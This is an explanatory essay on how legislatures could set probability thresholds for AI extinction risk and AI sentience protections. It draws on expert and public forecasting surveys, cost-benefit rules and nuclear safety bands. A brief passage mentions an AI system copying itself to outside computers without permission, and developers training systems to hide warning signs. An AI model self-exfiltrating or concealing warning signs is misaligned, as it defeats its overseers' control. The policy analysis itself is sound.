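If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to record it, score the forecasters or pay out on a bet. Survival to 2100 could be recorded, but it would give almost no reason to prefer the AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament to the superforecasters'. The two groups were far apart on the probability of extinction by then, but the median forecaster in each thought survival very likely.

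Whether an AI system has experiences, meaning that it feels like something to be that system, is a different problem, because plenty of people will be around to judge but they have no accepted test. A chatbot's statement that it is in pain is weak evidence, because the chatbot learned to write from people who feel pain and describe it. Surveys can show how many people believe that such systems feel, but not whether those people are right. If a law protected AI systems once the chance of experience passed 10%, legislators might never learn whether it had protected the right ones. More research might not push the estimate towards zero or one the way more observations did for the asteroid.

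### What a drafter can use instead

One substitute is an intermediate event, a smaller disaster that could lead to the one that matters. A rule about extinction could use forecasts of whether, within ten years, an accident or attack in which an AI system played an essential part will kill at least 10,000 people, as determined by a commission of inquiry. These forecasts don't cover extinction that happens without a smaller disaster first. Someone also still has to judge how likely the smaller disaster is to lead to extinction.

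That second gap may matter less than it seems. The 2022 tournament also covered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster at about 2.1%. Dividing the median forecasts for extinction (3% and 0.38%) by these figures is crude, but it suggests that experts gave such a catastrophe about a 25% chance of ending in extinction, and superforecasters about 18%. The two groups disagreed mostly about whether the catastrophe would happen, which survivors could check.

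An observable precursor of disaster could be an AI system copying itself to outside computers and running there for a week without permission, even if it does no harm. A precursor of experience could be a design feature that a theory of consciousness treats as important, such as the mechanism in global workspace theory that broadcasts information to many specialised parts of a system. A precursor of experience is only as good as the theory behind it, and the theories conflict. Like any proxy, a precursor of disaster can be gamed, because a developer can train a system not to show the warning sign without making the system safer. The law can also respond to an observable precursor when it happens, so a forecast helps only if the response takes a long time to prepare.

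The third option is to forecast what experts will conclude later. The question might be whether, on 1 January 2036, at least ten of fifteen researchers will judge it more likely than not that some AI system on sale has experiences. The rule would have to specify now how a national academy will choose the fifteen. This question will have a clear answer on a known date, but the panel could be wrong about whether any system has experiences. Forecasters would be predicting the judgment of researchers who may follow a fashion in their field or owe their seats to lobbying. The method works poorly for forecasting human extinction, because a panel can meet in 2036 only if humanity has survived until then.

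An intermediate event is the best of these options for extinction. The future panel is probably the least bad one for AI experience, because a system could start to have experiences without any visible change in its behavior.

A substitute event also needs its own threshold. If a legislature wants to act at a 1% chance of extinction, and accepts that one in four catastrophes would end in extinction, it should set the threshold for catastrophe at 4%.

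## Setting the level and who should set it

A legislature that wants to act at a 1% chance of disaster needs a reason for choosing 1%. The simplest reason compares the cost of acting with the cost of doing nothing. Suppose a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss of L. A government that takes the precaution pays C whatever happens. A government that does nothing has a probability p of losing L, so its average loss is p × L. Acting is cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, so the rule is:

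act when p > C / L

If spare transformers cost $2 billion and the blackout would cost $200 billion, the level is 2/200, or 1%. The solar-storm rule's 5% level would be right for the same transformers only if the blackout cost $40 billion.

### What moves the level

Few precautions work completely. If the transformers only halve the chance of the blackout, the same $2 billion removes half as much risk, so the level doubles to 2%. In general, the level is C/(e × L), where e is the fraction of the risk that the precaution removes. A drafter who doubts that a precaution works should therefore set a higher level for it, even if the event is frightening.

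An irreversible loss lowers the level because L keeps growing after the event. Suppose the damage is $200 billion a year forever. At a discount rate of 4% a year, the loss has a present value of $5 trillion, which lowers the level from 1% to 0.04%. At a discount rate of 1%, the loss is $20 trillion and the level is 0.01%.

The option of waiting for more evidence can raise the level. Suppose a one-year study will establish with certainty whether the blackout is coming, and a tenth of the danger falls within that year. If the probability of the blackout is p, a government that waits has a 0.1p chance of losing $200 billion during the study and a 0.9p chance of learning that it must buy the transformers for $2 billion. Its average cost is p × (0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 2), or 21.8p billion dollars, which is less than $2 billion as long as p is below about 9%. Real studies are less conclusive, so the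 right level would be somewhere between 1% and 9%. If none of the danger fell within the year, waiting would always be better, which is roughly why the space agencies held off planning a mission to asteroid 2024 YR4.

In the same study, the permanent $5 trillion loss raises the level only to 0.4%. How easily the precaution can be reversed also matters, since a government can resell transformers but can't easily undo a dam. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) lists reversibility among the factors that should determine how elaborate an agency's analysis of uncertainty is.

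### Why forecasters have no special claim to set it

Forecasters supply the probability p, but the level depends on the cost C and the loss L. Engineers can price a transformer, but no expertise settles how much a death in 2090 should count against a tax rise now.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) shows how much such choices matter. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe.) The paper calculates that a benevolent planner would give up at least 70% of yearly consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This result assumes a particular rate at which extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. At higher rates, the planner either refuses to build the technology or gives up almost all consumption to avoid the risk. If extinction would come only after a hundred years, the amount the planner would give up also depends heavily on how much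 the planner discounts the future, so two economists could accept the same 10% risk and still disagree about whether to act.

Familiarity with a risk doesn't qualify someone to accept it for others, either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would tolerate that risk from a plane or a nuclear reactor. Lab staff also have money and careers at stake. Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that one developer had asked the public or regulators what level of risk is acceptable, and scored its framework 0% on that criterion.

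### What the public can supply

People who will bear a risk are well placed to say how they would trade it against a benefit, but the public has no such advantage in judging how likely the event is.

The most direct recent answers come from an Australian survey of 933 people, reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026). Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living twenty years longer. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay.

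These answers imply values for L. Someone who refuses a 1% risk must think the catastrophe is at least roughly a hundred times as bad as the benefits are good. Self-interest doesn't explain this, because a person with fifty years left who cared only about lifespan, and expected the catastrophe to be fatal at once, would accept any risk up to about 29%. The people who refused must have been thinking of others, disbelieved the offer, or objected to making such a trade. The delay question implies a lower minimum. Someone who accepts a ten-year delay to reduce the risk by 4.5 percentage points need only think the catastrophe is about 22 times as bad as the delay.

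A legislature that followed the median respondent would restrict AI development at a risk level of about 1% or lower. Noetel puts expert forecasts of catastrophe at 2% to 12% by 2100, so the restrictions would apply immediately. But respondents gave up nothing by answering as they did, and one survey in one country is weak support for a statute. The survey's best-known result, that 94% expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, is the least useful for drafting. The risk of death in commercial aviation is 1 in 30 million per flight. AI has no equivalent of a flight, so someone would have to choose how to convert that figure into a level, and most respondents probably just meant "very safe".

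Other polls measure worry about AI. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) found that 64% of Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. In the United States, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These polls suggest that voters would welcome some rule, but none provides a number for the level that should set it off.

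A citizens' assembly can go further than a poll because its members, who are chosen by lot, hear evidence and argue with each other before they recommend anything. They can learn what a precaution costs and who would pay. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants an assembly that represents humanity's diversity, independent of both the labs and national governments, to decide how fast the technology advances. Independence from governments would protect the assembly from lobbying, but nobody would be obliged to enact its decisions. A more modest version is a national assembly that advises a legislature. The legislature should still set the number in law, because it can raise the money for the precaution and voters can remove its members.

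Levels can come out of public argument. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) traces its numerical targets for nuclear accidents to arguments about acceptable risk at public inquiries and to government policy statements.

### Two levels instead of one

ONR also uses two levels for each kind of risk. Above the upper one a risk is "unacceptable", and below the lower one it is "broadly acceptable". ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, gives these figures:

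| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Death of a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Radiation accidents at a site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10,000,000 a year |

Between the two levels, a risk is tolerable if the operator has reduced it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing the cost of each further improvement against the risk it would remove. The C/L comparison therefore still applies, case by case, in the middle band. Below the lower level, inspectors don't ask for improvements if the risk estimate is credible. An existing plant above the upper level can keep running only if its operator shows that nothing reasonably practicable would cut the risk in the short term, and inspectors should then want a plan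 to reduce it later. Otherwise they consider shutting the plant down.

The levels have no legal status of their own. Inspectors use them to decide where to look, and the binding duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. A lower limit of 1 in a million a year comes to about 70 in a million over seventy years, far above the one-in-a-million lifetime risk that sets off a review under the Clean Air Act.

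Drafters can easily make mistakes when copying such figures. Ziosi and colleagues give the limits for the public per "plant-year", whereas ONR states them per year for a person. A drafter who used the per-plant version would let someone who lives near two plants face twice the risk. ONR also warns that operators should not justify a short period of high risk solely by averaging it over a longer one. A probability trigger needs the same safeguard, or a company could stay below it by averaging a dangerous fortnight over a whole year.

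For the solar storm, a legislature might require nothing below 1%, reasonable precautions between 1% and 10%, and the full stock of transformers above 10%. Two panels with medians of 4% and 7% would then lead to the same duty, which they did not under a single level of 5%. Wider disagreements could still lead to different duties. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction from AI would fall in the bottom band and the experts' in the middle one.

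Ziosi and colleagues describe another way to set a level, by comparing a new system with existing ones. A principle in European transport regulation requires that a new system be no riskier overall than the current state of the art. This avoids putting a monetary value on a life, but it works only if the baseline is acceptable and doesn't change. AI developers often compare a new model with their previous one or a competitor's, so every release can pass while the total risk increases.

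### Risks too small to count

ONR's upper level for accidents that kill a hundred people is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the level fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the level for killing all eight billion people would be about 1 in 8 trillion a year, and no panel could tell whether a risk was above or below that.

The C/L rule always has this difficulty with enormous losses. At $10 million a life, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everyone would justify spending $80 million, and it is easy to think of new one-in-a-billion catastrophes. Lawmakers therefore need a de minimis level, a probability below which the law ignores a risk. Philosophers who defend the precautionary principle accept a similar limit. They first ask whether a harm is a realistic possibility, and only then let graver harms justify action on weaker evidence. The fear that 5G phone masts cause mass illness fails this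 first test, so the size of the imagined harm is irrelevant.

Deep uncertainty makes the cut-off hard to defend because the drafter has no probability to compare with it. Suppose a climate model gives an 18% chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050, but the model itself may be wrong. If it has a 1-in-100 chance of being right, and every alternative rules out the collapse, the overall probability is 0.18%. If it has a 1-in-1,000 chance, the figure is 0.018%. With a cut-off of 0.1%, only the first risk would count, although the two differ only in a guess about the model. The philosophers Carter and Peterson argued in 2015 that it is far from obvious how to combine a probability with the quality of the evidence behind it.

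An analyst can also get around the cut-off by splitting a 1% risk into twenty pathways of 0.05% each and dismissing them one at a time. The rule therefore has to apply the cut-off to the total risk.

A workable approach is to base the cut-off on the cost of the next step. An inquiry that costs $200,000 and could help prevent a $200 billion loss is worth holding at a probability of one in a million. An expensive duty needs stronger grounds. If nobody can supply a probability, officials can work from scenarios. In that case, the Institute of Medicine advises describing the bad outcomes and checking whether a proposed measure would eliminate their risk.

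### Protecting AI systems that might be sentient

A restriction on AI development makes companies bear C so that the public avoids L. A law that protects AI systems makes people bear C, and the loss it prevents, if any, is suffering in a system that can't vote or answer a survey reliably. A needless restriction wastes time and money. A needless protection could do the same, and it could also cause a disaster if it stopped engineers from switching off or retraining a dangerous system.

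The philosophers Sebo and Long argue for a very low level. They hold that humans have a duty to extend moral consideration to any being that, given the evidence, has a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. For the sake of argument they count 0.1% or more as non-negligible, though they think the true threshold is much lower and the true chance much higher. It is hard to get below 0.1% without great confidence. A sceptic who is 95% sure that only living tissue can be conscious, and gives a computer a 1-in-50 chance of meeting every other requirement, still arrives at 0.1%. Sebo told 80,000 Hours that the standard should not require that AI systems definitely matter, or even that they probably do.

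One objection is that a threshold of 0.1% lets in almost anything. Sebo and Long can reply that they ask only for some consideration, and that a being with a small chance of consciousness might get a small weight. But software is easy to copy, so small weights can add up. If each copy gets a thousandth of the weight of a conscious being, a company that runs a million copies has to give them as much total weight as a thousand conscious beings.

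Over-protection also harms people. According to *Can AI feel distress?*, a book review in Nature, society will needlessly restrict people's freedoms if it concludes too hastily that AI can feel distress. Long accepts that there are risks in both directions. In *Dangers on both sides*, he thought it very likely that no AI system of the time was sentient, but he saw a non-negligible chance that one was and objected to dismissing the question altogether.

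The number itself is a harder problem for a drafter. Sebo and Long chose 0.1% to be generous to sceptics, so their moral argument still holds if the figure is off by a factor of ten, but an error of that size would be a bigger problem in a statute. Two panels could, in good faith, give probabilities that a system is conscious that differ by a factor of a hundred, and no later event would show which was right.

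The philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids a numerical level in *The Edge of Sentience*, the book that Nature reviewed. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, proposes replacing the question "Is it sentient?" with "Is it a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither?" By sentience he means the capacity to feel good or bad. A system is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system and design precautions. An investigation priority does not meet this standard, but research could plausibly change that.

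Candidate status obliges decision-makers to consider which precautions are proportionate to the risk of suffering, but it doesn't set the level of protection. Birch would give that choice to an informed and inclusive democratic process, such as a citizens' panel. Experts would advise on the evidence, and the panel would then ask whether a measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with the society's other commitments. Decision-makers would revisit the answer periodically and when significant new evidence appears. Another review, Leonardo's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), contrasts this approach with policy by "expert decrees".

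Birch and colleagues' 2021 review for the UK government judged octopuses, crabs and their relatives by how many of eight indicators of sentience they showed, and it influenced Parliament's decision to bring these animals under its animal sentience law. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues note that everyone agrees we should avoid excessive risks of causing gratuitous suffering. What this means in practice depends on what counts as excessive.

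The legal scholar Adenitire objects that seeking agreement among people with deeply divided moral views may produce only a minimal standard of protection for animals. Including academics who deny that animals have any moral status could lower that standard further. A defender of Birch can answer that a minimum with wide support is more likely to become law and remain law, as the British case suggests, and that later panels can raise it. This answer is weaker for AI, because the companies that would pay for protection are rich and the possible victims have few advocates.

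Zuradzki argues that Birch gives priority to avoiding failures to recognize sentience and needs to justify this separately for each domain. This matters for AI because some protections could interfere with safety work. Zuradzki also wants a clearer distinction between kinds of risk aversion. Someone who most fears the worst outcome will protect AI systems in case they are sentient, while someone who most fears wasting effort will spend the money on animals that almost certainly feel pain. Birch's proportionality test allows for both concerns, but a panel would still have to choose between them.

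The two camps overlap more than this contrast implies. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which Birch wrote with Long, Sebo and others, argues that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. That standard is verbal, so an agency could interpret it broadly or narrowly.

A legislature could use the C/L rule to combine the approaches. A duty to assess a new system for signs of sentience, or to keep a copy of a retired one, costs little, so a level as low as 0.1% is reasonable and errors in the estimate do little harm. A ban on deleting or retraining systems could cost a great deal, so the legislature would do better to impose one only if published evidence supports a system's candidate status and a panel judges the ban proportionate.

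## Asking experts

Once the statute sets the level, someone has to supply the probability, and experts are the obvious people to ask. In the solar-storm case, the regulator could survey everyone who has recently published on space weather or power grids, or bring fifteen specialists together for two days as a structured panel. A survey costs little per answer and shows how opinion varies across a field, but nobody can ask a respondent what a strange answer meant. Panel members can explain their numbers to each other and revise them.

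### Who counts and who replies

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2023, 2,778 people replied, all of whom had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and say how good or bad this would be in the long run. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, and the mean was 9%.

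That 5% median would trigger a rule that applied "at 5% or above" but not one that applied "above 5%". A small distortion in the survey could therefore determine whether anyone has a duty.

The choice of experts may distort the result. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction was 3% among AI experts, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risk, and 4.75% among fifteen specialists in existential risk generally. A rule triggered at 4% would therefore take effect under the last group's median but not the other two, although the groups were so small that chance could explain the gap (the 95% interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%). Experts of the same kind can also give different answers to different survey teams. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of authors from two of the same venues, which covered the same range of outcomes and found a median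 of 2% for extremely bad ones.

AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 researchers in 2023 and 15% took part, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Women took part at about 66% of the average rate, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia at 84%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) puts the rate for authors with more than 1,000 citations at 69% of the average. These gaps bias the results only if the people who didn't take part would have answered differently. Seniority had little effect on forecasts of extreme outcomes. Researchers educated in Asia gave higher median probabilities of extinction, so their lower participation would have pulled the overall result down slightly.

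Opinions can also influence who replies, and this is harder to measure. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If such people were 1.4 times as likely to reply as everyone else, they make up just under half of all researchers, and the median for all researchers is below 5%. AI Impacts tried to prevent this bias by paying respondents and describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them.

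Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample. Worried researchers therefore probably did not produce the headline figure. But the result also weakens the case for putting that figure in a rule, because these respondents had at most discussed the topic a few times. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* questioned whether respondents analyze the risk carefully. Some may write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

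In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a University College London team (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about what worried them most. This is compatible with AI Impacts' survey, although it gives a very different impression of the field. A researcher can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about misinformation, which 86% of AI Impacts' respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Answers to an open question show which worries come to mind, which isn't something a legal trigger can use.

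AI Impacts, which has a competing survey, notes that the London team had a response rate of 4%. The answers were also old by the date on the paper, March 2026. Tech Brew (2025) points out that the researchers answered in summer 2024, before reasoning models arrived. A rule that relies on a survey should limit the age of the answers, counted from the day people gave them.

### What the question says

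AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second date should be close to the first or earlier. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years.

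Asking about tasks rather than occupations may not explain all of the difference in answers. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption, and only the people asked about occupations first had to think about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Someone drafting a legal rule that relies on a survey therefore has to specify the surrounding questions too.

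The median extinction forecast also differed between two wordings of the question. One random group gave the probability that AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and its median was 5%. Another gave the probability that humans' inability to control AI will cause this, and its median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and can't be more likely. The two groups' answers were similar, with 47% of the first group and 51% of the second answering 10% or more, a difference that could be chance. The median doubled because people answer in round numbers, so a few extra answers of 10% were enough to move it up from 5%. A rule triggered by a median of 7% or more would have applied under the second wording but not the first.

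AI Impacts tests its survey questions by having people think aloud as they answer. A regulator can do the same, and can also give two reasonable wordings of a question to random halves of the sample. If the two results fall on opposite sides of the level that triggers the rule, the survey does not establish whether the trigger has been met.

### A year or a probability

A questioner can ask by what year an event is 50% likely to have happened, or how likely it is to happen by a given year. Someone with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve. AI Impacts randomly assigned people to one of the two questions. For machines that can do every task, those who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, while the probabilities given by the others implied 34 years.

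A trigger with a fixed time horizon needs the probability that an event will happen by a given date. Asking experts for that probability makes events seem more distant than asking them for the year when the event will reach a given probability, and nobody has shown that it is more accurate. The regulator can put each question to half the sample, as AI Impacts does, and publish both results.

### The 2026 results

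The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel falls between a survey and a structured panel. The same experts answer new questions every month or so and write down their reasons. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A larger sample would measure average opinion more precisely but would not reduce the disagreement or the uncertainty.

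In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, if it comes, expected it in 2050. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, national security practitioners gave a median best guess of 2032 for AGI. The two surveys put different questions to different people, so their results don't show how much of the eighteen-year gap comes from each difference.

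The next round is closer to what a trigger needs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

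A rule with a 5% threshold and a horizon of 2100 would apply in the rapid scenario but not in the slow one. To combine the two forecasts into one number, an official has to know how likely rapid progress is. If the official ignores the moderate scenario and takes a weighted average of the other two medians, which is not strictly valid, the result reaches 5% when rapid progress has about a 38% chance.

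An official who looked for that chance in the institute's earlier report would have found 23%. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, points out that this was the experts' forecast of what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030, not the probability of rapid progress. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, that expert would expect a share of 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. The institute corrected the report. It had a good reason to ask about the share, because somebody can count the panel's votes in 2030 and score the forecasts. The blogger suggests also asking experts directly how likely rapid progress is.

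The newest survey result comes from *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. The questions differ too much for the results to show whether researchers have changed their minds. A preference for slowing down also combines a belief about the risk with a view about how much risk is worth taking, so a regulator can't compare it with the level of risk that would set off a rule.

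Surveyed experts sometimes split into two camps. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, 46% expected the ability to build frontier AI to stay with a few actors in 2035, 54% expected it to spread to dozens, and few chose anything in between. They probably split because one camp expects progress to keep requiring ever more computing power and the other expects methods that need less. A questionnaire can reveal such a split, but the camps have to talk to each other to find out whether either has overlooked something.

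### Running a structured panel

Protocols differ in detail, but a panel for the solar-storm rule could go through these steps.

1. The regulator selects members by published criteria and covers every part of the problem, from solar physics to the supply of spare parts. Fame is a poor criterion. When the ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues tested experts in 2011, their standing among their peers was a poor guide to how well they did.
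2. Candidates disclose their interests. A consultant to a transformer manufacturer gains if the duty takes effect, and a grid company's engineer loses. In a small field, the regulator may have to accept both and publish their interests.
3. A facilitator trains the members in probability, and in particular warns them that most people's 90% ranges are far too narrow.
4. Members answer practice questions to which the facilitator knows the answers, such as the highest current that instruments recorded at a certain substation during the storm of May 2024. They see their results immediately.
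5. Each member estimates privately. For a quantity such as repair time, the facilitator asks for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.
6. The group discusses the estimates, which the facilitator displays without names. Members explain what would have to be true for the highest and lowest to be right. They may discover that they had answered different questions.
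7. Members revise their estimates, again in private, so nobody has to back down in front of a rival.
8. Everyone writes down their reasons, including what evidence would change their estimate.

The ten volcanologists who judged the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site went through a similar process. Discussion is good at clearing up misunderstandings but does much less to resolve deep differences in outlook. Participants in the 2022 tournament had incentives to argue persuasively as well as to forecast accurately, yet the AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts were still far apart at the end. The protocol also can't prevent a member from slanting an answer to get a preferred result.

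### Scoring experts on known answers

Cooke's method uses the practice questions to test the experts. For each quantity, an expert gives three figures: a low one that the expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle one that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These figures divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

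Suppose three invented experts answer ten questions each, and the true values fall as follows:

| Expert | Below the low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |
| Cleo | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |

The score starts from a measure of how far the results depart from the ideal:

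D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fall in an interval, and p is the share that should fall there. The sum runs over the four intervals, and an empty interval adds zero. D is 0.89 for Ana and 15.0 for Ben. The score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, based on the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

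Ten questions are too few to separate Ana from Cleo, but Ben's result is very unlikely to be bad luck. Cleo might have caught every true value just by giving uselessly wide ranges. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which rises as the ranges get narrower. Information scores usually vary by a factor of two or three within a panel, whereas calibration scores can vary by a factor of hundreds, so Ben can't make up for overconfidence with narrow ranges. Whoever combines the answers can then weight each expert's by this product.

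This method scores estimates of quantities, but a trigger depends on the probability of an event. The regulator can often derive the probability from the estimates. If Ana's high figure for restoring power after an extreme storm is seven days, she is giving a 5% chance that it takes longer. If physicists put the chance of such a storm within ten years at 20%, multiplying the two gives a 1% chance of a blackout longer than a week in that period.

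It is difficult to test whether the scores predict accuracy on the real question, because the real answer is seldom learned. Colson and Cooke (2017) instead scored the experts in 33 panels on about 80% of the test questions and checked the combined forecasts on the rest. Weighting experts by their scores beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 panels, on a measure that combined calibration and information. If the weights made no difference, a result that good would occur about once in a thousand times. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and the score-weighted forecasts were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. An earlier reanalysis, Clemen (2008), had found no clear advantage.

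Cooke and two other colleagues later tested whether luck could explain the differences in performance. They randomly reassigned the experts' answers among the members of each panel, creating made-up experts who differed only by chance. The real experts differed far more. The scores therefore measure something lasting about a person, at least across questions of the same kind. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about elections and aliens weak for a panel on air pollution, whose test questions can closely resemble the real question, but strong for a panel on human extinction.

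### What official guidance allows

In 2006 the EPA asked twelve specialists how much a small cut in fine-particle pollution would reduce deaths, and used their judgments in its analysis of new air quality standards. The *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011), written by a group of agency staff, recommends considering this method for important questions when uncertainty is large and data are missing or in conflict, provided that qualified experts exist and there is time to do the work properly. It calls for a precise question, a balanced choice of experts, training, full documentation and peer review. It also stresses that the result describes what experts know at the time and does not replace new measurements.

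The white paper does not bind EPA. The reinstated 2003 version of Circular A-4 carries more weight. It requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty for rules with annual effects above $1 billion and calls asking experts a useful way to fill key gaps. It mentions Delphi methods, in which experts answer anonymously in rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. An American agency can therefore justify using a panel, but the circular does not specify how to choose the members or whether to score them. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance is much more specific and describes three full protocols, including Cooke's.

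### Where expertise stops helping

People become well calibrated when they make many similar forecasts and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do every day. A grid engineer sees faults every week but has never seen a week-long national blackout, so the engineer has learned a lot about how transformers fail and little about how often the whole system would.

Forecasts of AI progress have been less accurate over longer periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasts of AI benchmark scores one year ahead were mostly close, with one large miss. Thirty-eight questions from the 2022 tournament had answers by mid-2025, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on them. Both groups clearly beat educated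 members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

Newer forecasts have had similar trouble. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted a score of 33% on a coding benchmark by the end of 2030, and a model reached 33% on one of the benchmark's question sets soon after the survey closed. In the spring 2026 round, the median expert expected the best model by the end of the year to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

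Most of these errors run in the same direction, so asking more experts would not cancel them out. The institute's experts think an AI catastrophe by 2100 is five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress. If they underestimate the speed, their overall forecast of catastrophe is probably too low by their own reasoning. They could also overestimate or underestimate how dangerous a given speed is, and no benchmark result would correct that.

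## Asking the public

Alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. The graduates' median forecasts were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between the superforecasters' medians and the experts', so they looked as reasonable as either group's.

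### The same people, asked twice

The institute then asked these respondents again in a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each risk.

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after the examples | Ratio |
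|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The percentage answer would trigger a rule that applied at a 1% chance of extinction from AI, but the other answer would be 300,000 times too low. By comparison, the different wordings in AI Impacts' survey of researchers only doubled a median.

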